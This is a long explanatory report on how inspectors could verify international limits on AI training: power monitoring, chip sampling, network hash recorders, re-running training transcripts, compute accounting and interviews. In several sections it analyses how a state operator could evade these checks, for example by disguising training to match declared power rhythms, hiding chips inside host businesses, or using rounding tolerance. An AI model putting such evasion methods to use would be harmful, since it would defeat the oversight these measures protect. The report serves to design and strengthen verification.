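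On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements based on computation, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third of that. If he is right, training a model of that ability would now take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and another round of improvements would bring it below a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

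Regulators could try to measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect abilities gained later through reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

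Developers could also make the loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly without being much less useful. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. But inspectors could apply such a limit only by testing the model itself, so it would not make a power reading more informative.

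### What remains after a run

An inspector who arrived a month after a training run ended would find no residue of it in the building. A chip loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off or the next job overwrites them. The run leaves only the weights, the logs, and the knowledge of the people who worked on it.

Model weights are easy to move and copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because removing some from a declared store leaves less behind. That method doesn't work for weights, because copying them leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could watch an operator delete the weights and still not know whether another copy existed.

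The weights also contain nothing like the americium in separated plutonium, which shows when the plutonium was separated. A model that can describe an event from June must have had some training after that event, but this gives only the earliest possible date for its last round of training. It does not show where the training happened or how many chips it used.

Estimating training compute from a model's ability is unreliable for the same reasons that outsiders were misled about Claude. If a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had been in force in 2026, an analyst relying on public estimates might well have accused Anthropic of exceeding it with models that had stayed under it.

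Records outside the operator's control would be more useful. The Virginia utility whose line showed the rhythmic power swings of an AI data center had about a year of measurements, which the data center's owner could not erase. But ordinary records of energy use would reveal much less. They might show that the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example drew about 29 megawatts for four months, but heavy inference could also explain that.

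The people involved may be the most lasting evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A single training run probably needs far fewer people than the Soviet germ weapons program, which went 16 years without a high-level defection. Hiding the hardware may require more people than running it. MIRI argues that a run divided among tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit each one, and any technician might report it.

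A violation is also hard to undo because people keep what they learned from the forbidden run. The Cantonese project used 2,472 chip-hours on reinforcement learning, including 775 on attempts that failed. A team that already knew what worked could have avoided those attempts and used nearly a third fewer chip-hours. Even if inspectors found and destroyed every copy of a forbidden model, the developers could train another one with less computing.

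### A ban on all training

Negotiators could avoid many of these difficulties by forbidding all training on covered chips. Inspectors would then only need to show that training had occurred, not how much took place, what data it used or what model it produced. The likelihood ratios from the detection experiments would apply almost directly to whether someone had broken the rule. Lawful inference with a steady rhythm could still cause false alarms, and the machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning could still escape detection.

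A ban on all training with covered chips would make violations easier to identify, but it would severely restrict lawful users. A hospital could not fine-tune a model on its own records using those chips, and a university could not train a model to study it. Developers could not correct a model's faults or update its knowledge through further training. Safety researchers could not train models to test ways of making them safer. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen's proposal, an AI company devotes 68 percent of its computing to research and development, much of which the ban would stop.

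Other rules also reduce what inspectors have to prove, each at its own price.

| Rule | Evidence of a violation | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Declare any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A reliable total and no matching declaration | Declarations by the largest developers |
| Declare any run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The same | Declarations by many more developers |
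| Register any cluster above 16 H100s | The unregistered cluster itself | Registration and monitoring for anyone with three ordinary eight-chip servers |
| No training on covered chips | Training of any kind | No fine-tuning or research training on those chips |
| Keep covered chips switched off | Signs that the chips are running | No use of those chips at all |

The second rule is already controversial within the United States. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. An international agreement with the same threshold would face the same objection,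 and it would not remove the measurement problem, because runs close to the new limit would be as hard to judge as runs close to the old one.

Under a capacity rule, inspectors only have to count chips. US export controls, for example, ban certain chips from Chinese "supercomputers" above a set size. When three Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million H20s, IFP calculated that to obey the rule, the companies would have to spread the chips over some 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700. It also calculated that Tencent, one of the three, would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster small enough to be legal.

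Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, so the evidence was grounds for suspicion, not proof. But a visit could have settled whether the building contained more chips than the rule allows. The drawback of a capacity rule is that it treats a weather service and a secret AI project alike if they own the same chips.

Capacity rules also give people a reason to stay just below the limit. MIRI's original proposal covered any group of chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, including groups connected over a network. This already prohibited training a model across thousands of small sites, each below the limit. But as MIRI later recognized, if inspectors found one site, the operator could deny wrongdoing, and the site would contain too little evidence to prove it. MIRI therefore added a limit on memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require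 five times as many sites.

A less drastic ban would reserve some data centers for inference and allow training at others under closer monitoring. Lawful developers could continue training, but they would have to move their data and could no longer train on idle inference chips at night. The agreement would also need to specify whether an inference site may generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere. Allowing this would let the site contribute to a forbidden run without training a model itself, but inspectors could only enforce a prohibition by finding out where the answers go.

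Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete site shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. They expect governments to be more willing to accept an agreement if reliable checks let permitted work continue.

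## How much is a cover story worth when no trace is unique?

An operator would usually dispute an alarm from a power meter by offering an innocent explanation. If the explanation is false, it is a cover story. A good cover story brings the likelihood ratio of the evidence closer to 1 by giving inspectors a reason to expect the same evidence from a lawful site.

How far the ratio should fall depends on how common the innocent explanation is. If many lawful sites run jobs with the same rhythm as training, the alarm was already weak evidence before the operator explained it. It remains strong evidence if hardly any do, even when the explanation fits perfectly. Iran's suggestion that saboteurs had planted uranium would fit any particle inspectors found, but that alone gave them no reason to think sabotage likely.

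*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists unauthorized data centers and unauthorized AI development as separate violations, and each needs a different cover story. A state hiding a data center has to lie about what the building is, while a state hiding training in a known data center has to lie about what the machines are doing or what the work is for.

### A factory, an office or a data center

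An electricity meter is a good test of a building's cover story. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers sites with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's proposal would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same as 20 American homes.

Few ordinary buildings have such a steady load. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. If AI sites always did, a load that steady would be about 130 times as likely at an AI site as at an ordinary building of that size. A simulation of the whole US building stock contains a far smaller share of steady buildings and would raise that figure to about 65,000. Because the estimates differ so widely, a steady load is a good reason to visit a building but a poor basis for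 an accusation.

A state could get around this test by putting the chips inside a real business, such as a cold store. The cover story would then be true but incomplete. Parshall assumes that a host could mask the chips if it used at least five times as much power as they did, and estimates that 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s.

But a large training run would need many hosts. Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations within two years would take about 131 of these small sites. If inspectors visited possible hosts at random, their chance of missing every one would be

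(1 − share of possible hosts visited)<sup>131</sup>

Visiting 2.3 percent of the hosts over the two years, or about 2,650 a year, would reduce this chance to 5 percent. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A cover story that protects each site well can therefore fail to protect the network as a whole. Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take only 13 sites, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 visits a year. In Parshall's worst case, with small groups of chips hidden in much larger hosts, it would take nearly 40,000.

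These figures assume that inspectors never overlook the chips and that the electricity readings are genuine. Both assumptions are more reasonable for a government policing its own companies than for one checking a rival, which could falsify its utilities' data. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart think large-scale secret generation may be possible, since 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and some naval reactors produce more than that. They also caution that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other facilities.

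### The machines and their purpose

The operator of a known data center might claim that its machines are answering customers' questions, or that a power controller caused the suspicious rhythm. Inspectors could check such claims against a list of each site's innocent rhythms. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knew the list could adjust hidden training to match a rhythm on it.

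Operators would find it harder to invent an excuse if they had to commit to a story before any alarm. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every kind of work in advance, so that anything else would count as an anomaly. Even then, an alarm would not prove that anybody had trained a model. The detector flagged every reading from a run in which the model learned nothing because all its weight updates were discarded. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

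If the operator admits to training a model but lies about its purpose, inspectors need the data and the model, or someone who knew the real purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organizations likely to do restricted research, then use informants and intercepted communications. Governments could also run sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a secret project.

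According to the paper, AI research will probably be harder to detect than past weapons programs. Chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. A state could therefore find it easier to lie about a project's purpose than about what a large building is.

### One violator among 1,000 sites

Even a good test can leave inspectors unsure whether to believe an explanation. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 registered data centers is secretly doing forbidden training. Inspectors have no reason to suspect one site more than another, so the prior odds that any given site is the violator are 1 to 999. They test each site once, every lawful site has the same chance of causing a false alarm, and the errors are independent.

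The table compares three tests under these assumptions. Two use detection rates from the simulated building meter of Kimpson and colleagues, and assume that no other lawful training sets off the alarm. The third uses an imaginary trace that is 10,000 times more likely at a guilty site than at a lawful one.

| Test | Chance of flagging the violator | False-alarm rate | Lawful sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
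|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of power readings, no disguise | 96% | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| A day of power readings, best known disguise | 87% | 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| Imaginary distinctive trace | 100% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |

The 47 percent figure assumes the false-alarm rate the researchers aimed for. The slightly higher rate in their simulation, 0.15 percent, would lower it to 37 percent.

The results depend even more on the assumed number of violators, which is purely illustrative. If one site in 100 were guilty, the three chances would be 49, 90 and 99 percent. If only one in 10,000 were, the first two would be 1 and 8 percent, and even the distinctive trace would give only 50 percent.

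Suppose the day-long test flags a site, and its operator says the machines were working through a large batch of stored questions at a steady rhythm. If 1 percent of lawful sites do this and always set off the alarm, the actual false-alarm rate is about 1.1 percent, and the chance that the flagged site is guilty falls from 47 percent to about 7 percent.

The same kind of explanation would weaken the evidence from the distinctive trace just as much. If 1 percent of lawful sites left that trace, the chance that a site with the trace is guilty would fall from 91 percent to 9 percent.

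A second alarm at the same site would raise the chance of guilt from 9 percent to 90 percent if the false alarms in the five-minute test were random, but would not raise it at all if they came from the same ten lawful sites every time. In practice, false alarms would probably often recur at the same sites.

### The cost of keeping a story consistent

Inspectors can also check the operator's explanation. An operator who really ran a large batch job should have a customer, a contract and a bill. Questions should have come in over the network and answers should have gone out. Somebody on the staff should remember setting up the job.

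Suppose, again for illustration, that honest operators can produce matching records 95 percent of the time and dishonest ones 20 percent. Missing records would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 (80 percent divided by 5 percent) and raise the chance of guilt from 7 percent to 56 percent. Matching records would lower it to less than 2 percent. So an explanation that at first seems to help a guilty operator can leave them worse off if someone asks for the records to support it.

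A detailed story gives inspectors more to check. Iraq said its growth medium was for hospitals, but the drums were the wrong size for hospital use. A data center's figures have to agree with one another and with outside evidence. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a company that claims to rent out 20,000 of them around the clock should be able to show about $29 million a month in revenue, customers who recorded the same payments, and enough network traffic to account for the work.

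MIRI notes that the operator of a secret network of small sites could disguise its connections, limit its traffic and send misleading data. But inspectors at one site might still find evidence linking it to the others.

The staff would be harder to disguise. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 sites would occupy at least one or two technicians full time. Electricians and internet providers might also notice an unusual installation. If the operator left equipment broken for days to avoid visits, the site's power use would drop and then jump back, which could also attract attention. Placing the sites close together would reduce the number of technicians needed but concentrate power demand on one part of the grid.

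*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article in AI Frontiers, suggests that inspectors could also ask employees about their work. An employee with an invented job has to know what the job involves and describe it in a way that matches what colleagues say.

The Supermicro smuggling case shows how much work a false story about AI servers can take. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say false documents named that company as the end user, while the group shipped huge numbers of the servers on to China. The announcement does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identified it as Supermicro. One of Supermicro's co-founders is among the accused,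 though Fortune reported that the company itself is not.

Prosecutors allege that thousands of non-working replicas stood in place of the servers when the manufacturer came to audit the purchases in August 2025. Before a later US government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two of the people involved using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

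No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, counting boxes and reading serial numbers would have been a poor test, because the replicas were there to pass it. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have been a much better one. The scheme also created evidence, including the replicas, the video and the participants' messages to one another.

### Stories that are mostly true

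A state can make a cover story easier to maintain by making most of it true. A real cloud company has real customers, revenue and engineers, and could do some secret training alongside its ordinary work. Inspectors could confirm nearly every claim, and the only false one might be that a certain group of chips was idle or serving customers. They would have to compare amounts, such as how much computing customers bought and how much the chips could have done.

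A government, unlike a smuggler, may control the tax office, the electricity company and the telephone network, so their records could agree and still be false. Inspectors should therefore put more weight on records that foreign customers and suppliers keep, because the government can't alter them.

A cover story is usually more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If inspectors made one check a week, and each check had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the story, it would have about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 weeks and a 0.5 percent chance of lasting two years. But the checks would not be fully independent, because one good set of forged accounts could pass every audit that relied on it.

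The simulated power meter had a similar limit. Kimpson and colleagues found that it caught 44 percent of the best-disguised training runs within an hour and 75 percent within six hours, but that watching for more than a day would add little.

How long a story needs to last depends on the length of the training run. Parshall uses a simple model of the longest run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. The limit is

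longest useful run = 1 ÷ (*g*<sub>chips</sub> + *g*<sub>methods</sub> + *g*<sub>spending</sub>)

where the three terms are yearly growth rates for computing per dollar, the efficiency of training methods and spending. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement, with improvements of 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, it would be about two years. By slowing progress, such an agreement could make long secret runs worthwhile, but a state that attempted one would have to maintain its story for much longer.

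Whether a state takes the risk also depends on what it expects to win. In a model that Parshall takes from the mathematics of inspections, a rational violator goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90 percent. A government that expected an enormous gain might therefore gamble on a fairly weak cover story.

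### When the explanation is true

Honest operators' true explanations may sound just like cover stories. In the five-minute test, about ten lawful sites set off the alarm along with the guilty one. All the operators might say they had been running a batch job, and only the guilty one would be lying.

If the five-minute test ran all day, it would cause nearly 2,900 such disputes across the 1,000 sites. Inspectors would soon have to ignore most of them, which would help violators as well as innocent sites. The day-long test would cause about one false alarm a day across all the sites, few enough to investigate properly.

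A clean record does not fully clear an honest operator either. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a badly calibrated monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm during lawful work. To inspectors, its lack of alarms would have looked the same as that of a working monitor at an honest site.

A test with known training would expose a monitor this bad, but a subtler fault could pass it. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of calibration recordings, the monitor still caught almost all ordinary training but missed every reading from one disguised run. An honest operator therefore has good reason to let inspectors witness the calibration, so that nobody can later suggest tampering.

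The difficulty is greater for a whole country. A state can open every site it has declared, but that does little to show that it has no others. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that inspectors cannot fully rule out even very large hidden facilities. A government with no secret data center therefore could not prove that with any measurement.

A state may be able to clear itself of a specific charge with outside evidence, as Iran did when some of its uranium particles matched Pakistani equipment. An AI company might similarly point to a foreign customer whose records show what the chips were doing on a particular day. A general suspicion that the company was training something, somewhere, would be much harder to answer. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq's record of deception helped analysts dismiss an innocent explanation for its aluminum tubes that was probably true.

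Refusing to cooperate isn't reliable evidence of guilt either. An honest company may want to hide its model designs and customer data from a foreign inspectorate, while a guilty one wants to hide its training run. If both usually refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Delay and prevention

Some cover stories prevent detection because the evidence never becomes strong enough to contradict them. Others only delay a response until inspectors get the records to disprove them. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for nuclear inspectors, because a large training run can finish within a month and leaves behind nothing like uranium particles.

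Delaying detection would have been enough for the smugglers in the Supermicro case. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already left for China when the replicas went on display. An auditor who recognized the fakes could have prevented later shipments and helped identify the smugglers, but could not have stopped the servers that had already left.

A late discovery can still lead to penalties and make other states less willing to cheat. Parshall aims to find secret training within two years under a strict agreement, partly because the results of a finished run lose value as chips and methods improve. But two years would be too late if the finished model were dangerous from the first day.

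If the power meter worked as well on real sites as in simulation, detection would be the quicker step. Checking the operator's explanation could take much longer, as it did at Al Hakam.

An agreement could keep an operator from gaining much by stalling if it required a flagged site to pause until inspectors had verified its explanation. But the day-long test would flag about one lawful site a day among 1,000. If each check took a week, about seven lawful data centers would be idle at any time. Inspectors could avoid many of these shutdowns by asking for records first and pausing only the sites that failed to produce them within a day or two. Honest operators could meet that deadline only if they had kept the records before the alarm.

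## What can an inspection of a data center establish?

A nuclear inspector can swab a ventilation duct and send the sample to a laboratory, which can work out from the residue what happened in the building. Computation leaves no such residue, so an inspection of a data center is an audit. The operator declares which chips the site holds and what they have been computing, and inspectors check the declaration against the machines and records.

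Auditing is also a large part of nuclear inspection. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 of the IAEA's tools and concluded that the system works because the agency compares what states report with what its own inspectors find and what other sources publish. Some of these tools could be adapted for AI. For example, nuclear facilities must give the agency an itemized list of their material, and a data center could provide a list of its chips and other hardware. Krawec thinks this would be hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

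Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running part of the declared work, which is the most demanding check.

### The chips and the building

A visit would start with the operator's list of chips, giving the serial number and position of each one. Inspectors would choose positions at random and check that the right chip was there. Their chance of finding at least one missing or fake chip is

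1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>chips checked</sup>

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone, whether the hall should hold 20,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the same 300 checks give them a 26 percent chance, and they would have to check about 3,000 chips to reach 95 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal that an operator has moved a large group of chips elsewhere, but it is likely to miss the loss of a few.

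Inspectors can't rely on labels alone, since the smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved labels onto replicas. They could instead choose a calculation and time each sampled machine on it. A replica couldn't do the calculation, and a weaker chip would take too long. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, also contain a secret digital key that could identify them, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against a powerful state.

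Inspectors also have to look for chips that are not on the list. The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers and also looking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. A hidden room with 1,000 H100s would need roughly a megawatt of power, which would be obvious in the electricity use of a 10-megawatt site but is only 1 percent of the load at a 100-megawatt site.

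Before leaving, inspectors would install cameras pointed at the chips and at the gates where equipment enters and leaves. Most data centers already have security cameras, but the operator controls them. Scher and Thiergart note that nuclear arms treaties have included this kind of shared monitoring.

### Meters and network recorders

Inspectors could also leave instruments in place, such as the power sensors that Kimpson and others tested in 2026. A network recorder would provide further evidence of what data the machines received and sent.

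*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how a recorder could do this without giving inspectors the data. The recorder copies all traffic into and out of the site, calculates a hash of it and notes the time. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data, and nobody can practically find different data with the same hash. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. An operator who had done something else couldn't invent suitable traffic afterwards, because its hashes would not match.

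A recorder at the edge of a site reveals little about work that starts and finishes inside. Someone could also carry a finished model's weights out on a portable drive, which is one reason to monitor the gates as well as the cables. Recorders deeper inside the site would reveal more, but they would have to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that each one would receive around 100 gigabytes of traffic between servers every second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. The recorders would therefore have to save random samples or process the data immediately. The links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and tapping them would require redesigning proprietary hardware.

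Inspectors who collected the traffic inside a cluster would still have to confirm from it that the cluster ran only the declared program, and Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved that problem.

### Re-running declared work

The idea of repeating some of the operator's work comes largely from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It builds on a 2021 method, proposed by Jia and colleagues, for proving that somebody really did the work of training a model. Shavit's scheme has three parts:

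- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, called a training transcript, with the data, the settings and the weights at many points along the way.
- Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number of unmonitored ones.

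Inspectors would pick some chips at random, retrieve their snapshots, and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced each snapshot. They would then test each transcript by re-running short stretches of it on computers they trusted, starting from one saved set of weights and checking that they arrived at the next. A snapshot that matched no transcript would show that the chip had done undeclared training.

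The snapshot would give AI chips a residue that they don't leave naturally, and it would serve the same purpose as the plutonium in North Korea's waste. Inspectors would check the operator's transcript against the snapshot, because without it the operator could hand over a perfect record of some other run. A transcript that passes would also establish facts that a power meter can't, including how much computation the run took and what data it used.

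Re-running can take fairly little computation because inspectors need only a sample. Suppose a transcript divides a run into 1,000 stretches and 5 percent of them are false. A random sample of 59 stretches would include at least one false one 95 percent of the time. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, re-running that sample would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s about 17 days. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter stretches would reduce that to less than two days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many sets of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the 10,000 sets would take up about 20,000 terabytes.

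Random checks are much worse at finding a single false step. If an operator had joined the records of two different runs at one point, an inspector who re-ran 59 of 1,000 stretches of training would have only a 6 percent chance of including the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every stretch in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

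They also point out that a record can be reproducible and still false, if somebody found a way to construct it without doing the training. One defense is to require that the starting weights and the order of the data be random in a way that inspectors can verify. This works for training on a fixed collection of text, but not for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it goes, because there is no complete set of data to shuffle beforehand.

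A training run may not repeat exactly even when the operator is honest, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest operator could try to hide something within that tolerance.

### What researchers have tested since 2023

Researchers have tested parts of the scheme, but it is not ready for use in a treaty. Choi and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 on checking training records. Baker and colleagues report that in some of these experiments, the random differences between honest runs were small compared with the discrepancies that false records caused. They also describe the testing so far as limited and warn that someone may find new ways to fake a record.

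To check inference, inspectors would rerun recorded questions through the declared model and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the unexplained mismatch in current prototypes at about 1 percent. It argues that this would have to fall below 0.01 percent for the check alone to seriously hinder forbidden training. Nobody had demonstrated such a low rate when the essay appeared, although a later addition says the method is probably workable.

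The software in the chip is another unfinished part of the scheme. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state, and replacing the insecure ones could involve millions of chips. Many later designs therefore take their evidence from meters and recorders outside the chip.

The other is a place to re-run the work. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", where inspectors would supply and guard the chips and the operator would control what information left the building. They list building one among the remaining tasks. A Chinese site with Huawei chips would be especially difficult, because American inspectors might suspect that the chips had hidden functions, but a different make of chip would not reproduce the work exactly. The operator might have to convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware.

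In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still put the replaying of training segments in the category "requires R&D".

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Re-running can show that the declared work took place, but an operator could have done that work and something else too. Inspectors therefore need to know whether the declared work explains all the time that the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version,

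chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Utilization is again the uncertain term. Suppose an honest operator used 100,000 H100s for a month, or 72 million chip-hours, entirely on declared work at 35 percent utilization. Inspectors who assumed 50 percent would calculate that the work needed only about 50 million chip-hours. The other 22 million would look unexplained, and would be enough for about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. After three such months the unexplained total would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the inspectors would have grounds to suspect a violation that had not happened.

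Assuming 35 percent would clear this operator, but it would also clear a dishonest one who reached 50 percent, finished the declared work in 70 percent of the time and used the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues prefer the higher assumption and suggest helping honest operators run their work more efficiently so they can meet it. They expect methods that observe chips from outside to be most useful where a fairly small share of unexplained computing is acceptable.

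Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting if the chips couldn't work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Serving text to customers requires little communication between groups, but conventional training requires a lot. Inspectors could check the cables and monitor them with cameras, without seeing any code.

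The main drawback for lawful users is that the limits might rule out work with images or video. The method could also fail if developers found ways to train with less communication. It is already weak against developers who use a site to generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, since those answers are also mostly text.

### Interviewing the staff

Inspectors would also talk to the site's staff. An engineer can describe the jobs on the machines, a technician knows which racks have needed repairs, and an accountant knows who paid. Inspectors can compare their answers with one another and with the declaration. They can also ask whether the declared work makes business sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

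Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing people in neutral settings and guaranteeing their safety, to avoid the kind of interference that Iraq's government minders caused. Interviews need no new technology, but they are less useful if the people interviewed can lie convincingly, which a small, well-rehearsed group might be able to do.

### Which methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long each method would take to develop. For the simplest, inspectors mostly need permission to enter and talk to people, while the most informative require equipment that does not exist yet.

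| Method | Estimated development time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Under 1 year | Access to the site |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Under 1 year | Protection for people who talk |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Changes to network equipment, cameras |
| Monitoring the gates and perimeter | Under 2 years | Joint control of cameras and entrances |
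| Comparing power use with a witnessed sample of permitted work | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
| Re-running declared work | 1 to 5 years | Computers that both sides trust |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to chips | 2 to 5 years | New hardware in large numbers |

Baker and colleagues similarly expect that operators will probably be able to get around the methods based on chips, recorders and meters until substantial research has been done.

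Other assessments differ mainly in what inspectors would check. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that inspectors could begin visiting data centers almost immediately. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Both can be right, because the first is about counting chips and the second is about checking what the chips compute.

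An agreement signed in 2027 could therefore include inspections to check where the chips are, but inspectors might have to wait years for a reliable way to check what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can replace some of the missing technology in the meantime. An inspector who can read the code as it runs has less need for a trusted cluster, though few developers would want to show their code to a rival state.

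### Declared and suspected sites

All these methods work best at a site the operator has declared, because inspectors can install their instruments in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. Operators would also have to declare their workloads, and a technical body would coordinate re-running workloads.

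Without instruments, an inspector learns mostly about the day of the visit. If inspectors made one unannounced visit at a random time every three months, they would have less than a one-in-three chance of arriving during a 29-day training run. If they announced their visits well in advance, the operator could schedule the run between them.

With a sealed recorder, an inspector who comes twice a year can check the seals and read six months of records, so continuous monitoring doesn't require people to be on site continuously. Continuous staffing would be expensive, because keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, and 1,000 sites would need about 5,000. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer data centers, which would reduce the cost of either approach.

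At a suspected site, nobody has installed a meter or listed the chips before inspectors arrive, and the operator controls whatever logs exist. The inspectors may also arrive too late. Uranium particles remained at Dair Alzour nine months after the bombing, but in the nine months after a secret training run, the operator could erase the logs, move the weights and start using the chips for something lawful.

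The chips may be the most useful evidence left, if the agreement required their owner to register them. If the chips are gone too, empty racks and heavy cooling equipment would show that the building had been a data center, but inspectors would have to look for further evidence in electricity bills, purchase records and interviews. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspected sites only as a supplement to other methods, partly because inspectors first need to find the site, and partly because developers can increasingly spread training over many small sites.

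For suspected sites, the speed of access may therefore matter more than the quality of the instruments. A refusal to let inspectors in reveals little about what is inside, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal itself as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the operator was hiding. For less clear-cut problems, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

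### The arithmetic of visits

An inspection has to succeed twice:

chance of detection = chance of visiting the right site × chance of recognizing the violation there

Suppose one of 1,000 data centers is breaking the agreement and inspectors don't know which. If they visit 50 at random, they have at most a 5 percent chance of detecting the violation, because that is their chance of visiting the violator. If they would recognize the violation there only half the time, the chance of detecting it falls to 2.5 percent.

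Environmental sampling raises the second number for nuclear inspectors, since particles may reveal work that ended years ago. In a data center without instruments, that number could be close to zero. More visits of the same kind would then add little, as at Iraq's Al Daura vaccine plant.

Repeated visits help only if the violation lasts. If inspectors chose 50 sites at random every month and always recognized a violation, they would have a 46 percent chance of catching one that continued for a year. For a training run that ended within a month, the chance would still be about 5 percent. Visiting the sites in rotation would cover more of them, 600 in a year, but after each visit the operator would know that the inspectors would not return for a long time.

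The odds are better if the violation involves many sites. If it involved ten of the 1,000, a round of 50 visits would have a 40 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

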